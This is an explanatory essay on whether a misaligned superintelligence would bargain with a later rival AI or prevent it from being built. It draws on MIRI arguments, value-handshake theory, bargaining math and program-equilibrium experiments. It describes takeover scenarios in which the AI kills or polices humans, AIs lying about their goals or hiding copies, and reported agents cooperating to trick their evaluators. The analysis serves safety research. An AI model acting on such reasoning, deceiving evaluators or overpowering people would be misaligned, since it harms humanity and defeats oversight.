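# Would a misaligned AI bargain with a rival AI or stop it from being built?

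## What choice would a misaligned AI face if humans could build it a rival?

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its makers and humanity want. If one took control from people, its makers might still be able to build a second AI that was just as capable but had different goals from the first. The first AI could wait for the second and bargain with it, or it could prevent it from being built. This choice matters to humans because the first AI could kill them to prevent them from building the second.

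No AI has been in this position, so the evidence consists of argument, some bargaining theory and some arithmetic about growth.

No one has built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on controlling such systems for two decades, expects the first ones to be misaligned. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that training rewards behaviour but cannot install a particular goal. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a goal of eating well, and that taste led them to good food only until junk food was invented.

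A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an AI cared only about titanium cubes, its utility function could be the number of cubes. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. This AI would therefore prefer a guaranteed 60 cubes to a coin toss between 100 cubes and none, which averages 50. A trained AI would probably have a much messier utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, guesses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that it would have a hundred pieces, at least one of which would always score a little higher if the AI spent a little more energy.

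An AI like that has a use for everything it can get, up to the whole cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The endowment is enormous but finite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the long-run limits on a superintelligence as the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Anything one AI gives to another therefore leaves less for itself.

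### The argument from a second superintelligence

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the worry about rivals in a short post of April 2023, *But why would the AI kill us?* He was answering people who suppose that an AI indifferent to humans would leave them alone. His first answer is that the matter in living things holds usable energy, which an indifferent AI would take as long as it gained more energy than it used in taking it. The AI could use both the biosphere and the sun, and if it enclosed the sun to catch all the light, the Earth would freeze anyway.

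Soares thinks this already settles what an indifferent AI would do, but he adds another reason for it to kill humans. He argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence can build another if nothing stops them. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but the next one they build "could in principle be a problem". He doesn't claim that the second AI would win, but he says killing the humans looks easier than making everything the first AI owns solid enough to withstand whatever they come up with next. In a footnote, he adds that it also looks easier than monitoring them.

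Soares's case for extinction therefore doesn't depend on the rival. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he returned to the first reason, that people tend to die as a side effect when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends. But the second reason matters a good deal to anyone who doubts the first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied under the 2023 post, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Nobody has measured this, but if he is roughly right, resources are a weak motive, and a very slight fondness for humans would outweigh it. The AI could lose far more to a rival. If the rival could claim a tenth of the cosmic endowment (a purely illustrative figure), the first AI would lose a hundred million times as much as that billionth.

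In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, a superintelligence would not want humans to build other superintelligences that could compete with it for resources. The fullest statement with his name on it is MIRI's *The Problem*, which he wrote with Soares, Rob Bensinger and others. *The Problem* describes humans as a potential threat to any superintelligence, if only because they could build a second one with different goals. He and his coauthors think an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably take it. That prediction depends heavily on elimination being easy, and people dispute how easy the various methods would be.

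Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* reports on an interview Yudkowsky gave to the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, in which he described an AI that deliberately wipes out humanity to keep people from building competing systems. This motive distinguishes the scenario from his others, such as one in which an AI's power plants heat the planet until people cook. Those deaths are a by-product, and an AI that could shed the heat some other way would have no reason to cause them.

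People who had just lost control of one superintelligence might still build another. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would count that as a failure and build a new one, and if OpenAI gave up, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that the existence of unambitious AIs does nothing to prevent ambitious ones. The example also implies that even an AI with very modest goals has some reason to think about rivals, because the next model may have a use for the solar panel. If the first AI had openly seized power, people would have a motive besides profit. They might build another AI in the hope that it would fight the first, or threaten to build one in order to get concessions.

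### The options

The "incumbent" here is a misaligned superintelligence that already holds the dominant position, and the "late rival" is a second superintelligence with different goals that arrives after the incumbent is established. The incumbent has roughly four options.

1. It can let humans build the late rival and then come to terms. The two AIs might divide the resources and each keep its own goals, which is a partition. Or they might merge or compromise their utility functions instead of fighting, which people in the field call a value handshake.
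2. It can kill the humans, which leaves nobody to build the rival.
3. It can police the humans: leave them alive, but watch them or disable them so that they can't build one.
4. It can make a deal with the humans now, before there is any rival to deal with.

Prevention means any action that keeps a late rival from being built, whether or not it kills humans. Killing and policing are both prevention, but people who argue about this often go from "the AI would want to prevent a rival" to "the AI would kill everyone" without considering policing. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects to this inference. People put up fences without killing every large animal, and develop vaccines without wiping out every organism that carries disease. A superintelligence could presumably contain people, steer them towards other activities, or take away a few specific abilities. The comparison is loose, since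 no animal behind a fence can build something stronger than the farmer, but it shows that anyone who claims the AI would kill people has to argue for that separately.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* defends the fourth course. It argues for giving AIs economic rights so that humans and AIs can make small, mutually useful trades over a long period. Peace would then hold because both sides gain more from trade than from war, which is also how trade is supposed to keep countries at peace. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* cites a similar arrangement among animals, in which gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves have learned to leave the young monkeys alone.

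Wolves and geladas are fairly close in strength, but an incumbent AI is by definition much stronger than the humans it would be trading with. MIRI argues against proposals like this on the grounds that trade stops protecting the weaker side once the stronger side gains more by overpowering it than by trading.

A deal between a misaligned AI and humans would also have to cover the potential rival. Presumably the humans would promise not to build one, but they are a great many people in competing companies and countries, and a promise from some of them wouldn't bind the rest. The AI would want to check that nobody was building a rival, and a deal that allowed it to carry out inspections would start to look like humans agreeing to be policed.

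The courses also differ in how easily the incumbent could reverse them. An AI that polices people this year can kill them or bargain with them next year. Killing them rules out the other three courses, unless the AI has kept some way to bring people back. Waiting for the rival is also hard to undo, because once a second superintelligence is running, the incumbent can no longer get rid of it by dealing with humans alone.

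### An existing rival and a possible one

Yudkowsky believes that superintelligences could reach reliable agreements with one another, and that a superintelligence wouldn't want humans to make any more of them. These beliefs are compatible because they are about different situations, though an AI that is so good at making deals might seem to have little reason to fear another AI.

In a made-up example, two equally strong AIs already exist, and everything within reach is worth 100 to whoever controls it. Each AI would have an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20, so each can expect 40 from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80. If they split everything peacefully, each gets 50. Both prefer the split to war, and it is too late for either to prevent the other from existing.

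Now suppose that the second AI doesn't exist yet, so the incumbent holds all 100. If it lets humans build an equally strong rival and then splits the 100 with it, it ends up with 50. If it uses 1 to stop the rival from being built, it keeps 99. A deal is still better for the incumbent than war, but preventing the rival is better than either.

That comparison assumes that the humans would certainly succeed. If they might not, the incumbent should multiply what the rival would extract by the chance that it ever appears. With a 10 per cent chance of a rival that would get 50, the incumbent loses 5 on average by waiting, so prevention is worthwhile if it uses up less than 5. If the chance is instead one in a million, and the rival would arrive so late and so weak that it could get only 1, the average loss is a millionth of a unit, and the incumbent might reasonably not bother with prevention.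 The choice therefore depends a good deal on how strong a bargaining position a latecomer would have, and on whether it could matter at all against an AI with a head start.

A rival that nobody has built also can't make an offer. Humans could try to bargain on its behalf, by threatening to build it or by offering not to. But if MIRI is right that developers can't choose what a superintelligence will want, humans couldn't predict what terms the rival would accept, or whether it would do anything for them once it was running.

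Soares's argument concerns a rival that hasn't been built yet, which is a harder case than a rival that already exists. Even if AIs would prefer a deal to a war, an AI might still stop the other party from coming into existence. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have both cases in mind in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They warn against giving absolute power to a mind that would be free to kill its neighbours or make sure it never has any.

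### What the question takes for granted

All of this assumes an AI that pursues goals, is indifferent to humans, and is already dominant. People dispute each of those assumptions. A reviewer in Lawfare called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. The choice between bargaining and prevention arises only if alignment has proved too hard and a misaligned AI has overthrown humanity.

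The case for expecting an AI to be goal-directed rests on the work it would be built to do. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both require the system to keep returning to its target as obstacles come up. The system doesn't need feelings to do this. The chess program Stockfish plays to keep nearly every pawn without wanting anything in the human sense, and saying that a superintelligence "wants" something is shorthand for behaviour of that kind.

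Christiano objects most to the claim that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to humans. He argues that preferences form in a messy way, so he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident an AI wouldn't care even slightly about the civilisation that made it. Soares granted in his reply that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone.

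Soares attributed part of his disagreement with Christiano to the question of how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is hard, several AIs may develop at the same time, and each will have existing rivals to worry about before any possible ones. One participant in the same discussion personally judged the plausibility of several competing groups to be no more than 80 per cent. Another pointed out that several AIs could agree to split the universe among themselves without negotiating with humanity. Such a group would be in much the same position towards any later AI as a single incumbent.

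Humans must also still be alive and able to build a rival. MIRI thinks self-replicating industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. That is speculation about technology nobody has, but if it happened that fast, the misaligned AI might never have to decide what to do about a rival, because its factories would have killed the people who could build one.

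## How would a value handshake work?

If the incumbent let humans build a late rival, the two AIs would need to agree on terms. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives a simple example of a value handshake in *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI a 40 per cent chance. So instead of fighting, each replaces its own programming with that of an agreed successor, which tries to fill the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

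Alexander wrote the essay for April Fools' Day, and it ends up arguing for the existence of something like God. The odds are illustrative, but his reasons for avoiding a war are serious enough. Either AI might lose everything. Both would have to build weapons with resources they could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weak afterwards that a third party could destroy it. A losing superintelligence might also do something terrible before it was defeated, such as triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy the universe. And if both AIs can predict who would win, and how, there isn't much point in fighting.

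These reasons wouldn't matter equally to both sides. An incumbent that is 99 per cent sure of winning has little reason to fear defeat, though it may still worry about the damage a desperate loser could do.

### Merging or dividing

Giving each AI half the universe would also avoid a war, but Alexander thinks superintelligences that trusted each other would prefer to merge. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a merged AI could put each to its best use without trading. It would also present a united front to any third party.

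Merging could let two AIs use resources more efficiently than dividing them would. Suppose there are 50 units of resource A, each of which can make 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and 50 units of resource B, each of which can make 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI split both resources evenly, the paperclip AI makes 50 paperclips from its 25 units of A and 25 from its 25 units of B, for a total of 75. The thumbtack AI likewise makes 75 thumbtacks. A merged AI would turn all of A into 100 paperclips and all of B into 100 thumbtacks, a third more of each.

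The AIs could get the same result by trading. After the partition, the paperclip AI could swap its 25 units of B for the thumbtack AI's 25 units of A, and they would again make 100 of each product. Merging therefore helps the AIs only to the extent that they would otherwise trade badly or not at all.

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared trading with merging, starting with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, which arise when the people running a company pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Dai suggested that AIs face the same choice but might find merging much more attractive. He described an AI merger as something like creating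 a third AI, which presumably would have no interests of its own to pursue.

The gain from merging disappears if every resource serves both goals equally well. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each of which can make either 1 paperclip or 1 thumbtack. An even partition gives 50 of each, and a merged AI couldn't make more than 100 objects either. Superintelligences that mainly need energy may be close to this case, since a joule is about as useful for making paperclips as for making thumbtacks.

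The AIs might then gain more from a common defence, or from having goals that conflict less than making paperclips and making thumbtacks do. Alexander describes a deal between an AI that wants to protect all sentient beings and one that wants paperclips, in which each gives up something that matters much more to the other. The paperclip AI spares a small, undeveloped civilisation, and in exchange the other AI turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

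### What a 60-40 successor would make

Alexander doesn't specify the successor's utility function. An obvious candidate is a weighted sum, 0.6P + 0.4T, where P is the number of paperclips and T the number of thumbtacks, but an AI with this function would make no thumbtacks from 100 units of resources that serve both goals equally. Each unit would add 0.6 to its score as a paperclip and only 0.4 as a thumbtack, no matter how many paperclips it had already made. The thumbtack AI would have given up a 40 per cent chance of winning a war and received nothing in return.

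A weighted product, P^0.6 × T^0.4, does give the mix. If the successor made no thumbtacks, its score would be zero. Moving a small amount of resources from thumbtacks to paperclips raises the score in proportion to 0.6/P and lowers it in proportion to 0.4/T. The score is highest where these effects cancel, when P is 60 and T is 40.

| Paperclips (P) | Thumbtacks (T) | Weighted sum, 0.6P + 0.4T | Weighted product, P^0.6 × T^0.4 |
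|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 56 | 45.9 |
| 60 | 40 | 52 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

With resources A and B from the earlier example, the two formulas agree when paperclips get 60% of the weight and thumbtacks get 40%. In the weighted sum, a unit of B counts for 0.6 as one paperclip and 0.8 as two thumbtacks, so the successor makes 100 of each product. At 80-20, those values become 0.8 and 0.4, so the weighted sum leads to 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The weighted product leads to 120 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. A late rival would probably be the weaker party, so it would have good reason to care which formula the successor used.

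Maximising the weighted sum leads to extreme outcomes because both AIs have linear goals, for which twice the resources are worth twice as much. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of the number of objects it wanted, maximising a 60-40 weighted sum would produce about 69 paperclips and 31 thumbtacks. With logarithms, it would produce exactly 60 and 40. The weighted product ranks outcomes exactly as a weighted sum of logarithms does, so a successor that maximises the product acts as if both goals had diminishing returns, even though neither parent's goal does.

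The split that maximizes the product also doesn't depend on the units each AI uses, because changing the units only multiplies the product by a constant. In a weighted sum, an AI's goal would count for a thousandth as much if the AI counted its paperclips in thousands instead of singly, even though it would make the same choices.

But a product rule can miss the gains from merging if the AIs apply it to one resource at a time. With equal exponents, it would split A evenly and then B evenly, giving each AI 75, the same as the partition. If they apply it to both resources together, each gets 100. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives a similar example, in which Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth much more to Bob. The product rule gives tokens to both of them, although they would both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice.

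### Merging into an "irrational" AI

Some things can't be divided, such as a single machine that can serve only one of the two AIs' goals. If the successor maximises the product of the two sides' expected utilities, it would rather hold a 60-40 lottery for the machine than give it to either side outright, because that would leave the other side with zero and make the product zero.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would never strictly prefer the lottery to its best outcome, since the average of several outcomes can't be higher than the best of them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* contrasts this with Nash bargaining, which can strictly prefer a lottery because it picks the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains.

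Dai (2008) had noticed the difficulty years earlier. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, he argued that two AIs that follow standard decision theory might refuse to merge into an AI that also follows it, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. He concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to be bound by that theory, and that we need a broader definition of rationality.

If the successor applied the product rule again after the lottery had picked a winner, it would see that one side was about to get nothing and would want to draw again. The parents would therefore have to build it to carry out the policy they agreed on before the draw. The researcher Scott Garrabrant describes Nash bargaining as a way for agents to agree on a policy instead of a single action. In *The Geometric Expectation*, he compares it to choosing without knowing which of the parties you will turn out to be.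 On that reading, the exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 are the chances of turning out to be the paperclip AI or the thumbtack AI.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Weighted sums are still the standard way to combine utility functions, because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the theorem to a machine that acts for two parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If both parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

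The proof is easiest to follow on a graph that plots every policy the machine could follow, with one party's expected utility along the bottom and the other's up the side. The machine can also toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies, which gives it every point on the straight line between them, so the plotted region has no dents or holes. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the region's upper-right edge. At any point on that edge, you can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum of the two utilities than the one at that point.

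This is consistent with the 60-40 example, in which the weighted sum failed to give the mix. When every resource serves both goals equally, the edge is a straight line from 100 paperclips to 100 thumbtacks, and the 60-40 mix is on it. The ruler lies along the whole line, and its slope corresponds to equal weights, which rate every split the same. If paperclips get even slightly more weight, the best point jumps to the end where there are no thumbtacks. So some weights always fit an efficient merger, but they aren't the shares each side gets, and they may not pick out the split the AIs agreed on.

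Critch (2017) acknowledges in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that on a flat stretch of the edge, his method guarantees only that the machine ends up somewhere on that stretch. He suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves, a change that would leave the parties only very slightly worse off. He also points out that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't determine what two AIs should agree on, and they would have to bargain over the weights.

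AIs that stay separate could benefit from weighted sums too. Caspar Oesterheld argues that civilisations that can't communicate get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. Suppose one AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and another gives thumbtacks 0.9. The first will turn a unit of B into 1 paperclip instead of 2 thumbtacks, and the second will turn a unit of A into 1 thumbtack instead of 2 paperclips. If each made the other product instead, there would be one more paperclip and one more thumbtack.

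### When the AIs have different beliefs

In Alexander's story, the AIs agree on their odds of winning. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes shared beliefs, and Critch and Russell show that giving each side's values a fixed weight can be wasteful when the sides' beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, they get 20 each. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

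A robot with fixed weights won't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below a third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is above two-thirds, Alice gets it. In between, the robot always cuts the cake in half.

To be efficient, the robot must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot later observes. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight and gets the whole cake. The arithmetic resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, but it changes whose goals the robot serves. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

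Critch and Russell had people, companies and states in mind, but their proof doesn't require the parties to be human. If an incumbent and a late rival disagreed about how much usable matter there is in distant galaxies, they could build a successor that gave more weight to whichever of them turned out to be right. This wouldn't work for a disagreement about which of them would have won a war, because after a merger there would be no war to observe.

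The result applies only if the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two superintelligences that pooled their evidence might well agree, in which case the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch suggests that if only one of them had important information, the other might accept a lower weight in exchange for it.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that shifts its weights like this. They tested it on a small simulated grid, where it moved one square at a time. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ground was icy and that a fifth of the agent's moves would fail.

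When the researchers ran the agent in a world without ice, it set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. The first party had considered eight successes certain, while the second had given them a probability of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so the first party's weight grew about sixfold relative to the second's. In the icy world, the agent's first move failed. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

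Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. In the world without ice, the party that wanted goal 2 expected a high reward until the agent turned, when its expectations dropped sharply. They worry that a party in this position might be tempted to stop cooperating. An AI that had really replaced itself with the successor would no longer be around to back out, but the other side would need some way to confirm the replacement.

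### AIs without utility functions

These formulas all need two utility functions, and a trained AI might not contain one. Its goals might be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network, in a form that even the AI itself couldn't read and combine with another AI's goals. In the online discussion *Why Should We Expect AIs to Coordinate Well?*, Dai responded to the objection that, in that case, saying AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could merge theirs.

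He thinks an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit representation of its values. Its values would then be less likely to drift, and the AI would be harder to manipulate and could coordinate with others more easily. But he thinks two AIs could merge before reaching that point, by negotiating and then jointly building a successor whose values were a compromise between their own. He expects this to be much easier for AIs, and to take far fewer resources, than the closest human equivalent, which he suggests might be having and raising children together.

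The AIs wouldn't need a formula for this, but they would need a way to give a new AI the goals they had chosen. MIRI argues that humans can't do that by training. A superintelligence might well have found a method, especially if it had already rebuilt itself several times without losing its original goals. An incumbent that took over soon after its own training might not have found one yet, and would then face much the same problem its makers failed to solve.

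Dai adds that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would find it easier to represent their values explicitly and to build a joint successor, which he considers bad news for humans. It would be fairly easy to check whether a successor cared about paperclips, but much harder to check that it had inherited many complex preferences, which might include a slight concern for people.

A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that an AI could trivially cooperate even with a near-copy of itself, and expected most AIs to end up working individually for some group of humans. Dai is more optimistic about copies, arguing in *AGI Will Drastically Increase Economies of Scale* that copies of one AI that all serve the same person could coordinate easily without explicit utility functions. But those copies already share a goal, and an incumbent AI and a late rival would not.

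If two AIs couldn't describe their values well enough to merge them, they could still divide the resources. Each would only need to know which of two portions it preferred. In the example with resources A and B, an even partition would yield 25 fewer paperclips and 25 fewer thumbtacks than a merger, but the AIs could make up that loss by trading.

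## Could rival AIs trust each other enough to merge?

If two AIs agreed on a successor, or on a border between their territories, each would still need to believe that the other would keep the agreement. Merging into a successor is riskier than dividing territory, because an AI that has replaced itself can't back out. Before merging, each AI would want to know that the other has the goals and strength it claims, that the successor will carry out the agreed compromise, and that the other hasn't kept a copy of itself.

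An AI can gain by lying about its goals. A successor that maximises P^0.6 × T^0.4 with 100 units of resources makes 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. Suppose the thumbtack AI falsely claims that its first 50 thumbtacks are worth nothing to it. The successor will then maximise P^0.6 × (T − 50)^0.4 and make 30 paperclips and 70 thumbtacks. An AI can also gain by lying about its strength. If the thumbtack AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war but convinces its rival that the chance is 50 per cent, it gets 50 thumbtacks instead of 40.

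Hidden copies may be harder to rule out than lies, because software is easy to copy. An AI could hand over its factories, shut itself down in full view, and leave a copy elsewhere that later tries to seize control of the successor. The incumbent would probably be harder to check than the newer rival, because it may have had years to spread to places the rival has never seen, while the rival has just started up on computers that humans built.

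### Inspection and joint construction

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest some ways rival AIs could come to trust each other in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it is honest. If that is too hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Or two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may seem like a lot of trouble, but think it would be worth it, because AIs that can guarantee their promises can make many deals that would otherwise be impossible.

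They don't describe a design for any of these methods, and each leaves something unchecked. An AI that opens its mind for inspection could hand over a file that isn't the program it is running. Opening its mind would also reveal its military plans to the other side. An AI that rewrites itself to be legible has to show that the new version is in charge and that the old one is gone.

Building a third AI avoids some of these problems, because only the new AI has to be easy to inspect and understand. The two rivals would first agree on a design, then build it at a site that both can watch. They would gradually transfer their resources to it and shut down once it had everything.

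Transferring resources gradually makes cheating steadily less attractive. Suppose the paperclip AI has 60 units of military strength and the thumbtack AI has 40, and each gives the successor a tenth of its original strength at every step. If the paperclip AI attacks before the first step, it has 60 units against 40. After one step, it has 54 against the 46 that the thumbtack AI and the successor have combined. After two steps, it has 48 against 52, so it no longer has the advantage.

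These figures are illustrative. They assume that the successor sides with whichever parent kept the agreement and that strength can be handed over in small pieces. A parent whose strength lies in a single weapon can't hand over a tenth of it. The schedule also doesn't cover anything a parent has hidden.

Both AIs must also be capable enough to judge the design of their joint successor. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't take part in such a deal, because they couldn't tell whether a design would cheat them. A late rival much less capable than the incumbent might have the same problem.

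### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have a simple model of agents that can inspect each other. It starts from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2 points if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 0, although both would prefer 2.

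In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. He considered this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

When both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't need to trust each other or to meet again. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that McAfee described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

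An incumbent and a late rival are unlikely to have identical code, and this arrangement fails if there is even a trivial difference. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this problem by looking for a mathematical proof about what the opponent will do. They can cooperate with a program whose code is different, but never with one that defects.

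A simple program of this kind is DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof up to a certain length and cooperates only if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, provided they can search long enough proofs. This isn't obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does.

Two DupocBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both DupocBots cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this if-then claim, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

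A program can also simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does, but two programs that keep simulating each other may never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates without simulating. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

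Two programs that are both willing to cooperate may still fail to do so if they default to different actions when they find no proof. CupodBot is the reverse of DupocBot: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, settling a question that Critch and others had left open. The two programs' searches mirror each other, so either both find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate, contradicting CupodBot's proof that it would defect. So neither finds one, and each takes its default action.

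Program equilibrium also doesn't determine who gets what. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least its threat point, which is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the game above, the threat point is 0. In one equilibrium, therefore, the first player's program always cooperates and the second's cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. The first player would average 0.2 and the second 2.6, but the first would have no reason to switch programs, since switching would get it at most 0.

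### Experiments with programs and language models

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The simulation paired programs at random, and those that scored above average became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. With a different library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

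The researchers then gave each program only the probabilities of facing each opponent. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Cooperation increased as the programs had more information about each other, except in some narrow ranges where they had very little. This supports the idea that inspection helps, though Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which programs they included.

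Superintelligences don't exist yet, so they can't be tested, but language models can already write and read programs like these. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models understand such code. The models read 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 87.6 per cent of the programs. It still scored 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Those are good scores for a 2025 model, but the programs were short and the questions were yes-or-no. An AI deciding whether to give up its existence in a merger would presumably want greater accuracy.

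In a second study, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten separate runs of ten rounds. In each round, each copy wrote a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten moves of the game. Before writing the next program, the copies could study their opponent's previous one and the results. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid. In the Coin Game, a player scores 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one of that colour.

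The deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents and took only a moderate amount from the cooperative ones. The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the models relied mainly on their opponents' past moves. Two AIs would merge only once, so they would have no such record to rely on.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to work out which type would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. They also cite an earlier experiment in which AIs that learned by trial and error, and could see each other's workings, failed to settle on cooperation.

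We can learn very little about superintelligences from these results. One model played both sides, the stakes were points, and a player who got a bad result could write a better program for the next round. Most importantly, the models revealed only the programs they had written, not their own minds, and a model can write an honest program for a game whatever its own goals are.

AI systems have also shown signs of cooperating outside such games. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports that some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to get information for others during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But those agents shared the goal of tricking the system that was evaluating them, whereas an incumbent and a late rival would have to cooperate despite having different goals.

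### Can an AI verify a neural network?

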